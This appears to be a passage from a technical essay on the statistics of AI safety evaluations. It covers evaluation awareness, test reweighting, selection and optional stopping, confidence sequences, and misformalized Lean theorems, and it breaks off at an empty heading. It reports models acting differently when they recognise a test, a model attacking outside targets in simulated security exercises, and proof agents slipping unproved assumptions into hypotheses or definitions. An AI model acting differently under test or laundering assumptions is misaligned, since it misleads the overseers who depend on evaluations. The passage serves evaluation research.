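Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values bias their answers, added a statement to every prompt that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Bias fell greatly in almost every model. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, the system prompt included a statement that safety researchers would review the reply. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. These experiments measure the effect of telling a model about a test, which may be larger than the effect of the model suspecting one itself.

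Other researchers alter a model's activations to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model cooperated more with misuse but deception and power-seeking changed little. Such interventions may also affect other behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues altered Qwen3-32B's activations too strongly, it returned empty replies.

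In some studies, a model's awareness of being tested has little effect on its behavior. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models, and the answers changed little or not at all. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model seems largely able to tell tests from real use. The effect probably varies by model and task, so a small effect in one study is weak support for a guarantee about another system.

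The direction of the error also varies, because a model may misjudge what a test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognizes an alignment test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of safety.

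A test can make a system look more dangerous than it is if the system recognizes that the test isn't real. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard security exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute is still investigating.

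### When reweighting can help

When test prompts are drawn at random from the wrong population, the results can sometimes be corrected by reweighting. Suppose half of a test's 1,000 prompts are hostile, compared with 1% in deployment. The system fails on 25 of the 500 hostile prompts and none of the 500 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 2.5%, but the estimated rate in deployment is only 0.01 × 5%, or 0.05%. The upper bound is higher than this estimate, because finding no failures in 500 ordinary prompts still allows a failure rate of about 0.60% on ordinary use.

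Reweighting failure rates has much the same requirements as weighted conformal prediction, so it can't recover the missing 2% in the earlier example, where there are no results to reweight.

Reweighting test results to match deployment also fails when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x in a test, and g(x) the probability that it fails on the same prompt in deployment. Reweighting changes how much each prompt counts, but it still averages f rather than g. If f is zero for every prompt, the reweighted average is zero, however large g is.

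Discarding the prompts that the model recognized as tests would require a reliable way to identify them, and Donnelly and colleagues found none among the methods they tried. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's activations. None was reliably better than chance, although the model was relying on fairly obvious cues to recognize tests.

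The remaining option is to make tests resemble deployment. Deployment simulation does this by starting from real conversations. In Williams and colleagues' simulated ChatGPT conversations, the rates on three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

Agents are harder to simulate because they work with files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools' responses, then showed another model pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to judge which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated conversation 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original conversation, the code and other records.

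A later simulation with GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse, at 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though several other models had produced that traffic. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol only on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, close to the 53% for all tasks. This suggests that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but the comparison can't rule out unstated awareness.

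### The defence that tests are harder than use

Developers often build safety tests from difficult cases. OpenAI's standard test set consists of real conversations in which its existing models gave poor replies, and the company warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If a system fails more often on such prompts than in deployment, the test's upper bound on the failure rate still holds in deployment but is looser than necessary.

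Williams and colleagues' data for GPT-5.4 mostly support this defence. The table shows six of the nine categories they compared.

| Category | Unsafe replies to hard prompts | Unsafe replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

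In seven of the nine categories, the hard prompts produced unsafe replies at least 60 times as often as real use did. For non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the test rate was 0.0% but the rate in use was above zero, so the observed test rate was not a cautious estimate. This doesn't contradict a properly calculated upper bound. A test with no unsafe replies would need about 65,000 prompts to bring that bound below the rate of unsafe extremism replies in real use.

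A test that is harder than deployment can also predict changes between models poorly. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate of unsafe sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard prompts but rose by two thirds in deployment. Deployment simulation also predicted the wrong direction here. Across 27 comparisons between successive models, the hard prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 16 times and deployment simulation 20 times.

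To show that tests err on the safe side, a developer would have to compare test and deployment rates for each kind of failure, with the same grader, over several releases. An average over all failures could hide an unsafe error in one category, such as extremism. The developer would also have to search real traffic for failures that no test covers. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a hard test of hate speech or self-harm provides no safety margin against it.

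Prompts that defeated older models may be easy for a new one, especially if its training targeted the same weaknesses, so the developer needs fresh prompts that are difficult for the new model. Contrived prompts are also easier to recognize as tests. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, it may fail less often on these prompts than in deployment, even though the prompts are harder. Comparing its replies to hard prompts with its replies to equally hard requests in real traffic would help show whether this happens, but for a new model those requests arrive only after release.

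## Choices made after seeing the data

The 0.30% ceiling after 1,000 clean prompts assumes that the evaluator fixed the system and the number of prompts before seeing any results. A developer who tests several versions and reports the best one breaks this assumption, and so does an evaluator who keeps testing until the numbers look good. Readers can easily miss the assumption, because whether a theorem makes it often depends only on the order of the words.

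### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A filter might block a prompt only if it exactly matches an entry on a list. If the developer writes the list in advance and tests it on 1,000 random harmful prompts, then by Hoeffding's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that the share blocked in the test exceeds the true share by 3.9 percentage points or more.

Now suppose the developer copies the 1,000 test prompts onto the list after seeing them. The filter blocks 100% of the test prompts and, since long prompts rarely repeat, almost no new ones. Hoeffding's inequality is still true, but it is a pointwise guarantee:

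for every list, P(the gap is below 3.9 points) ≥ 95%

A list chosen with the data needs a uniform guarantee:

P(for every list, the gap is below 3.9 points) ≥ 95%

Under the pointwise guarantee, each list has its own small set of misleading samples, and together these sets can include every possible sample. The uniform guarantee is stronger because one set, with probability at most 5%, contains the misleading samples for every list. The learning bounds proved with a double sample are uniform, but no uniform guarantee holds for the blocklists, whose VC dimension is infinite.

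The sentence "with high probability the bound holds for every model" could mean that the bound has a high probability of holding for each model taken separately, or that it has a high probability of holding for all models at once. A formal statement in Lean has only one reading, because Lean takes the variables and hypotheses in the order they appear.

### A law of large numbers at a random point

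Coretto found only one real gap in the classic theorems, a confusion of these two guarantees. It occurs in a common proof that the maximum likelihood estimator, the parameter value that makes the data most probable, has roughly normal errors in large samples.

Let ℓ(X; θ) be the log-likelihood of one observation, θ₀ the true parameter and θ̂ the estimate. At θ̂ the derivative of the total log-likelihood is zero. Expanding that derivative around θ₀ gives

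0 = (1/√n) Σ ℓ′(Xᵢ; θ₀) + [(1/n) Σ ℓ″(Xᵢ; θ̃)] · √n(θ̂ − θ₀)

where θ̃ is some point between θ̂ and θ₀. The central limit theorem handles the first term. The usual argument then says that the bracket converges to a constant "by the law of large numbers", the theorem that averages of independent draws converge to their expected value.

That theorem is pointwise, meaning that for every fixed θ, the average of ℓ″(Xᵢ; θ) converges with probability 1. But θ̃ depends on the data through θ̂, so Lean would not accept the substitution of θ̃ for a fixed θ. Each θ has an exceptional set of samples on which convergence fails. Each set has probability zero, but there are uncountably many of them, so for every sample, a data-dependent θ̃ could take a value at which convergence fails.

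Coretto also proved in Lean that pointwise convergence is not enough. The proof gives functions fₙ that converge to 0 at every fixed θ, and points aₙ that converge to 0, such that fₙ(aₙ) = 1 for every n. For example, fₙ(θ) can be 1 at θ = 1/n and 0 everywhere else, with aₙ = 1/n.

The classical repair uses uniform convergence. Write fₙ(θ) for the average of ℓ″ at θ and f(θ) for its expected value. Then, for θ̃ in a neighbourhood of θ₀,

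|fₙ(θ̃) − f(θ₀)| ≤ (largest |fₙ(θ) − f(θ)| in the neighbourhood) + |f(θ̃) − f(θ₀)|

The first term on the right goes to zero if the convergence is uniform, no matter how θ̃ is chosen. The second goes to zero if f is continuous and θ̃ approaches θ₀. Mathlib had no uniform law of large numbers, so Coretto proved a substitute for one-dimensional parameters. If all the functions fₙ share one bound on how steeply they can change, then pointwise convergence on a closed, bounded interval is uniform. This is because no function can change much between neighbouring points of a fine grid, so convergence at the finitely many grid points is enough to control the whole interval.

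Coretto traces the repair to results by Ferguson and by Newey and McFadden, and notes that van der Vaart deals with the random point explicitly in his proof. But a reader who sees only "by the law of large numbers" can't tell that the step needs more than that law. The order of quantifiers was the issue Coretto met most often in the project.

### The best of 20 configurations

Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations of a system, with different system prompts, filters or sampling settings, on 1,000 prompts each. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low can reach

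1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Reporting the best result makes matters worse, because it favours lucky configurations. If all 20 have a true failure rate of 0.31%, there is about a 60% chance that at least one passes every prompt, and the developer can then report a ceiling of 0.30%, which is only slightly too low. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance that at least one passes every prompt is still about 12%, compared with 0.7% for a single configuration chosen in advance.

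A union bound restores the guarantee. The chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the developer can allow each configuration a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. The ceiling after a clean run becomes

1 − 0.0025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.60%

This holds whichever configuration the developer picks, and for whatever reason. It also holds if all 20 configurations answer the same 1,000 prompts, because a union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent.

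The ceiling rises slowly with the number of configurations. It is about 0.98% for 1,000 configurations and about 1.7% for a million. The count has to include every configuration the developer would have reported if it had done well, including those left out of the paper, so a reader who sees one clean run can't tell whether the right ceiling is 0.30% or 0.60%.

The configurations that tuning could produce are harder to count. Suppose the developer runs a configuration, sees how many of the 1,000 prompts failed, adjusts the system and runs the same prompts again, for up to 20 runs in total. The last configuration depends on the 19 earlier counts, each of which could have taken 1,001 values. A union bound over every configuration that could have arisen therefore has about 1001^19 terms, which puts the ceiling on the failure rate at about 12.6% after a run with no failures. This is a worst case,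 and developers probably use far less of the information in the counts when they tune a real system.

If the developer learns only whether each run was clean, and stops at the first clean one, there is only one possible path through the configurations. The third, for example, can arise only after two unclean runs. There are therefore only 20 possible configurations, and the ceiling is 0.60% again. The ceiling depends on how much the test results can influence the choice, and a test operator can limit that influence by releasing less information.

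The simplest remedy is to choose a configuration with one set of prompts and test it on 1,000 fresh ones. The configuration is fixed before the test, so the original 0.30% applies.

### One more batch after a failure

Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far is also a choice made after seeing the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees under this "optional stopping". Each look at the data is another chance to get a favourable result by luck, and someone who stops at the first favourable result will keep it even if it is misleading.

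Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated testing affects the chance of a false alarm in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). They considered normally distributed data with no real effect, which the analyst tests at equally spaced intervals, each time with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
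| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

With no limit on the number of looks at the data, a false alarm is certain. A 95% confidence interval fails in the same way, because it excludes the true value exactly when the test raises a false alarm.

For a run with no failures, however, checking the results repeatedly does not weaken the guarantee. After n prompts without a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the ceiling falls below p only once the run has passed about 3/p prompts without a failure. A run has at most a 5% chance of getting that far, no matter how often the evaluator checks.

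Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of reporting a ceiling that is too low. Suppose an evaluator wants to report a ceiling of 0.30%, and the true rate is just above that. The evaluator plans to test 1,000 prompts but, after one failure, extends the test to about 1,580, the size at which one failure gives a Clopper–Pearson ceiling of 0.30%. After a second failure, the evaluator extends it to about 2,100, and after a third, to about 2,580. Each ceiling would be valid if the evaluator had planned a test of that size in advance. But the chance of eventually reporting 0.30% rises from 5% with no extension to about 7.6% with one, 9.4% with two and 10.8% with three.

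Evaluators can avoid this by planning when they will look at the data. Clinical trials often use group-sequential designs, which divide the permitted 5% among a fixed schedule of looks. An evaluator with no schedule needs a bound that holds at every sample size at once.

### Ville's inequality

Such bounds come from a theorem about gambling. Suppose someone claims that a system's failure rate is p, and an evaluator bets against the claim, starting with $1. Before each prompt the evaluator names a rival rate q. If the system fails, the evaluator's wealth is multiplied by q/p, and if it passes, by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

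p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

so the game is fair. The evaluator can change q after every result but has to name it before the next one. Wealth in a fair game like this is a non-negative martingale, a quantity that never falls below zero and whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. To prove it, let the gambler stop on reaching $20, or after a million prompts if that never happens. Stopping this way doesn't change the average outcome of a fair game, so expected wealth at the end is still $1. The gambler ends with at least $20 if the target was reached, and at least zero otherwise. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, expected wealth would therefore be more than $1. The same argument works for any limit on the number of prompts, so the bound also holds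 for a game without end.

The evaluator can bound the failure rate by playing the game against every possible p at once and discarding any rate against which wealth reaches $20. The chance that the true rate is ever discarded is at most 5%. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) gives this argument in a few lines. The ranges that remain after each prompt form a confidence sequence. *Time-Uniform, Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Sequences*, by Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, defines this as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over an unbounded time horizon.

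The evaluator may now stop whenever the results look good. If the range excludes the true rate when the evaluator stops, the wealth from betting against the true rate must be at least $20, and the probability that this wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes out this step for learned models of random systems.

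### How to bet against a failure rate

The strength of the bound depends on the bets. Naming q = 0 every time stakes everything on the system never failing. After n clean prompts, wealth is 1/(1 − p)^n, which for n = 1,000 reaches $20 when p is the familiar 0.30% ceiling. This also shows that the evaluator can check a clean run repeatedly without invalidating the bound. But the first failure reduces the wealth to zero, and the evaluator can't learn anything more.

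Another strategy is to spread the initial dollar evenly over all rival rates from 0 to 1 and leave each part on its own rate. This is an example of the method of mixtures, a standard way to build such games that *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) compares with updating the bet after each result. After k failures in n prompts, wealth is

1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)]

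where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts fail. A third strategy puts 50 cents on each of the first two.

| Method | Ceiling, no failures in 1,000 | Ceiling, one failure in 1,000 | Allows stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, fixed sample | 0.30% | 0.47% | Only while the run is clean |
| All on no failures | 0.30% | None | Yes |
| Even mixture | 0.99% | 1.24% | Yes |
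| Half on each | 0.37% | 1.31% | Yes |

The split strategy sacrifices little if the system turns out to be clean, and still gives a bound if it isn't. The evaluator has to choose the strategy before the test, because picking the best row afterwards would be another choice made after seeing the data.

The evaluator can also keep the lowest ceiling reached so far, as *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* proves. If the split strategy gives 0.37% after 1,000 clean prompts and the next prompt fails, the evaluator may still report 0.37%. This is valid because the 5% already covers the chance that any ceiling along the way was too low.

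With 20 configurations, the evaluator can account for both stopping and selection by raising the target for each configuration from $20 to $400. The split strategy then gives a ceiling of about 0.67% after a clean run of 1,000, whichever configuration the developer picks.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a group-sequential design with a known schedule of looks can detect effects more readily than a method that allows stopping at any time. It also warns that a Bayesian rule, such as stopping once an effect is 95% probable, doesn't automatically control false alarms. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an evaluator who commits to a maximum sample size can use a target below $20, but may lose the guarantee by testing past that maximum.

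Ville's inequality is also useful for monitoring a system after release. One study in the *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2026) used betting games to detect changes in the mix of texts that language models were classifying, and false alarm rates stayed below the permitted level on six datasets. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein, 2026) constructs conformal prediction sets that keep their expected coverage at whatever time the analyst chooses, even if that choice depends on the data.

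All of this assumes the game is fair when the claim is true. If the evaluator chooses harder or easier prompts in response to earlier results, the chance of failure on the next prompt is no longer p, and the calculation above no longer holds. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can use the data to decide when to stop, but not which prompts to draw.

### FormalSLT and its warning

Robert Sneiderman's Lean library *FormalSLT* contains machine-checked confidence sequences. In June 2026, the library's paper, *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, described an early one for a finite set of models with losses between 0 and 1. It uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over both models and sample sizes, without martingales.

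A union bound can cover infinitely many sample sizes if their shares of the 5% shrink fast enough. For example, sample size n can receive 5%/(n(n + 1)), because these shares add up to 5%. For one model and 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's margin then grows from 3.9 to 9.2 percentage points. Covering 20 models as well raises it only to 10.0 points.

The library has since added martingales and Ville's inequality. Its current documentation, *FormalSLT*, lists a paper on a machine-checked confidence sequence built by the method of mixtures, accepted as a poster at COPA 2026, the conformal prediction symposium held that September.

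The documentation also describes a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a model drawn at random from a distribution. The user may choose that distribution after seeing the data, but the bound gets looser the more the distribution differs from one fixed beforehand. In *FormalSLT*'s version, the bound holds on a single event for every such choice and every sample size from 2 upward. Sneiderman adds that this result is "uniform over sample size, but it is not an optional-stopping theorem."

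That warning does not rule out stopping early when a bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, because the bound then also holds at the one where the evaluator stops. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) states that simultaneous coverage at all sample sizes is equivalent to coverage at every stopping time. The second implies the first because one possible rule is to stop the first time the interval is wrong.

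An optional-stopping theorem guarantees that a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has an expected wealth of at most $1 when they stop, whatever their stopping rule. A limit on how often wealth reaches $20 doesn't imply this. For example, a quantity that is 1,000 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise reaches 20 only 5% of the time, as Ville's inequality would require, but its average is 50.

The difference matters to an evaluator who wants to combine tests. The product of two independent e-values is also an e-value, because its average is still at most 1 under the hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process by the same limit, applied at every stopping time. This property fails in KAPPA's counterexample to Henzi and Ziegel. The PAC-Bayes theorem lets an evaluator stop early and report a bound, but it doesn't by itself provide a number that the evaluator can multiply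 by the next test's e-value.

AI agents write much of this mathematics. *From Agents to Axioms* describes a run of about 62 hours in May 2026 in which agents proposed edits to the *FormalSLT* library. The edits were treated as untrusted and entered the library only if they compiled, contained no unfinished proofs and passed a check of their axioms. Of the 67 proposed edits, 60 were accepted.

Those checks don't show whether a statement is the right one. In *Formal-AVS*, Aidan Yang tested seven automated solvers on 60 Lean theorems about confidence sequences. With a single attempt, no general-purpose model proved more than 22. Aristotle, a specialized prover from the company Harmonic, proved 53 and also showed that three of the target theorems, all of which the other solvers had accepted, were false as stated.

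### Selective submission to leaderboards

Public leaderboards show selection among configurations on a large scale. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the lead-up to Llama 4.

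If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the best score is on average about two standard errors too high. A 95% interval around it misses the true value about half the time. In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's account of how much private testing matters. Votes cast after a model's release are fresh data, so a score based only on them would not have this bias.

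A second advantage is access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company with more of the users' prompts can tune its models to them, and fresh votes from the same users don't remove that advantage. Whether the resulting score is misleading depends on whether the reader cares about those users or some other population.

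### Repeated use of one test set

Studies from 2019 found that years of reusing the same test sets had inflated scores less than many had feared, although the theory seems to predict severe inflation. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but the models that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. If years of tuning had produced the high scores, the newest models should have lost the most. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

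In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants in these competitions see their scores on one test set throughout, and a second, hidden set decides the final ranking.

The union bound partly explains these results. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so if a million models were fixed in advance, the true accuracy of the best scorer would, with 95% confidence, be at most 1.3 percentage points below its score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), by Mania, Miller and colleagues, offers another reason. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score than the number of models suggests.

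Later work on language models found clearer problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match the benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Some of the drop probably came from test questions in the training data, which cannot be corrected for by counting the configurations tried.

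The reassuring studies are also a poor guide to safety tests. Overstating accuracy by one percentage point hardly matters when accuracy is 75%, but an error of that size is more than three times a claimed failure rate of 0.30%. Safety tests often have 1,000 prompts or fewer instead of 50,000, and developers tune their systems to remove the failures those prompts reveal.

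## When a checked theorem does not say what the paper claims

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the published statement it should translate, and Lean's kernel can't detect the difference. AI agents now write many of these translations, and people often don't review them, as with most of Garg's 203 statements. A paper's claim that Lean accepted its proof can therefore be true even though the theorem in Lean is weaker than the printed one.

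### How a valid proof can mislead

Suppose a paper says that Lean has checked its bound of 0.30% on the failure rate p after 1,000 clean prompts. The Lean version could mislead readers in at least six ways.

| Defect | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Added hypothesis | The theorem assumes the inequality that it should prove | The theorem's list of hypotheses |
| Definition that hides an obligation | The definition of a "valid test" already includes a correct ceiling | Every definition that the theorem uses |
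| Hypotheses that nothing satisfies | p is above zero, but no test can ever fail | An attempt to construct an example |
| Restricted range | The theorem covers only tests of up to 10 prompts | The types and limits of the variables |
| Unproved axiom | The author declares a version of Hoeffding's inequality that omits independence | The output of "#print axioms" |
| Fault in the checker | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | A second, independently written checker |

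An added hypothesis does no harm if the paper mentions it, as Yang and colleagues do for the exchangeability step in their coverage theorem. The same Lean file would be misleading in a paper that claimed a complete formal proof.

Lean's arithmetic can make a definition wrong. Dividing by zero gives 0 in Lean, much as an average that doesn't exist is 0 in Mathlib. Suppose a definition counts a system as certified when its number of failures divided by its number of tests is at most 0.3%. An untested system then counts as certified, because 0/0 = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. If an author defines a safety margin as allowed failures minus observed failures, the margin can never be negative, even when there are more failures than allowed.

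### A safety theorem that applies to no system

Lean would accept the following theorem about a test of 1,000 prompts. It has four hypotheses:

- The failure rate p is greater than 0.
- Each result is a failure with probability p.
- The results are independent.
- Every result is a pass.

The conclusion is that p is at most one in a billion.

In a formal statement, each result is a function on a sample space, which contains every way the test could turn out. The last hypothesis, "every result is a pass", therefore means that no possible test contains a failure, though a reader might take it to describe one run without failures. The probability of failure is then 0, which contradicts the first hypothesis. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also accept a proof that p is at least 50%. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Its proof contains no "sorry" and needs no unusual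 axioms.

Deleting the first hypothesis removes the contradiction, but the theorem then covers only systems that never fail. In a correct version, the clean run is an event that may or may not happen, and if p is at least 0.30%, the chance that all 1,000 tests pass is at most 5%.

An author can show that a theorem isn't vacuous by proving that some example satisfies its hypotheses. For the correct version, 1,000 tosses of a biased coin would work as the example. Even then, a language model's test results may not satisfy the hypotheses.

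### Conditions that agents add to finish a proof

An AI agent that can't prove a step can simply assume it. In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "hypothesis laundering" when the agent adds the missing step to the main theorem's hypotheses, and "definition drift" when it puts the step into a definition. Either way, the file compiles without a "sorry".

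Their system gives one agent the job of auditing the others. For each hypothesis of a main theorem, and each condition in the definitions it relies on, the auditor looks for a basis in a standard textbook by van der Vaart and assigns one of four labels:

- "High-confidence" means that the textbook states the condition.
- "Implied" means that the textbook's wording presupposes it. For example, a distribution can have a covariance matrix only if its variances are finite.
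- "Lean-artifact" means that Lean needs the condition to express the mathematics. The auditor has to name the specific need, and "implicit in book" is not an acceptable reason.
- "Potential-drift" means that the condition has no basis in the textbook. The agents try to remove it, and only a person can approve keeping it.

The full audit has seven checks. Two are mechanical searches for unfinished proofs and unexpected axioms. Four compare the theorem's hypotheses, conclusion, technical constraints and definitions with the textbook. The last tests whether the main assumptions can all hold at once, which would catch the vacuous safety theorem. Software also compares each theorem and its definitions with a saved copy, so that an agent can't change them unnoticed.

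The first of two case studies concerns a theorem that limits how well any estimator can perform in the worst case. The textbook allows any "bowl-shaped" loss function. When the agents got stuck, they proposed four extra assumptions: that the loss is coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the error grows; that the loss is continuous; that the estimator's average risk is bounded; and that the quantity to be estimated is a measurable function of the parameter. Requiring coercivity would weaken the theorem, because it excludes any bowl-shaped loss with a cap, including one that is always zero. The auditor labelled all four assumptions as potential drift, and the agents found another proof that needed none of them.

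In the second case, the agents added two unsupported conditions to a theorem about estimation in models with infinitely many parameters, and a third appeared in an intermediate version. They later moved the two conditions out of the theorem and into the definitions of a "tangent set" and of differentiability. The conditions no longer appeared in the theorem's list of hypotheses, the file compiled, and `#print axioms` showed nothing unusual. The auditor then compared the definitions with the textbook's, which have no such conditions. The agents had to restore the original definitions, and because no small repair was possible, they redesigned the proof around one of the textbook's examples.

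The finished library has about 80,700 lines, and none of its five main theorems has a condition labelled as potential drift. Both case studies are about conditions that the audit caught, so we can't tell from them how many it misses. The mechanical part of the audit checks only that each hypothesis has an entry in the audit document. An agent judges whether the entry is right, and Wei and colleagues write that the agents settled most discrepancies without asking a person.

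Zhang and colleagues left more of the work to people in their formalization of learning theory. Humans planned the proofs and broke them into lemmas, and Claude filled in the details under supervision. The project took about 500 hours and produced roughly 30,000 lines.

### Textbooks that agents translated

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, measured how often agents' translations differ from their sources. They had agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, in a project called OpenMath, and also examined two other teams' projects. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each Lean statement with the corresponding text and counted it as different if the text's statement didn't follow from it.

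| Project | Subject | Statements judged | Different from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | Numerical methods | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | Analysis | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% |

OpenMath had the highest rate, although it contained no "sorry" and no added axioms. One of the textbook's theorems is about square matrices of any size, but the agents proved it only for sizes 1 to 7. Elsewhere they added a limit on the size of a matrix, or defined only one of the three quantities that the textbook defines together.

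Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts on OpenMath by hand. They agreed with all ten verdicts that a statement was acceptable and with eight of the ten that a statement differed from the textbook. If the same proportions held for the whole project, about 34% of the statements would differ, instead of the judge's 42%. Ten verdicts of each kind are too few to make that estimate precise.

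The 25% figure for M2F mostly shows how often its Lean code disagrees with its own descriptions, because M2F itself wrote the comparison text for all but 30 of the 1,864 statements.

Meek and colleagues also had one model translate the Lean statements back into English and another compare the result with the original text. The overall rates were similar, at 40%, 26% and 19%. But the two methods agreed on only 73% to 78% of individual statements, so one verdict from either method is weak evidence about a particular theorem.

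### Faults in Lean benchmarks

The sets of Lean problems used to benchmark AI provers also contain misformalizations. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers on 13 versions of five such benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Many were only warnings, for example about a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. Of the findings, 398 had a machine-checkable certificate of a real defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

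Dividing the 398 certified issues by 10,300 would not give a valid error rate, because many problems appear in several versions. The issues are also unevenly spread, with 208 of them in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems. The checkers flagged 199 axioms there. If a benchmark declares a problem as an axiom, a prover can "solve" it by citing the axiom.

One of the vacuous problems came from an early version of CombiBench. The problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence, and the Lean version encoded this as the condition that no natural number below N is a period. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Zero therefore counts as a period, and no sequence satisfies the hypotheses.

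Misformalizations can lower a prover's score by making a problem impossible to prove, or raise it by making the problem easier than intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. The prover Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a Lean version that was easier than the problem Erdős had in mind, and nobody had noticed the difference until then.

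Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to find errors of meaning that the automated checkers can't detect. On a set of 92 problems, many with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. A model like this can narrow down what needs to be read, but people still have to decide which flags are right.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

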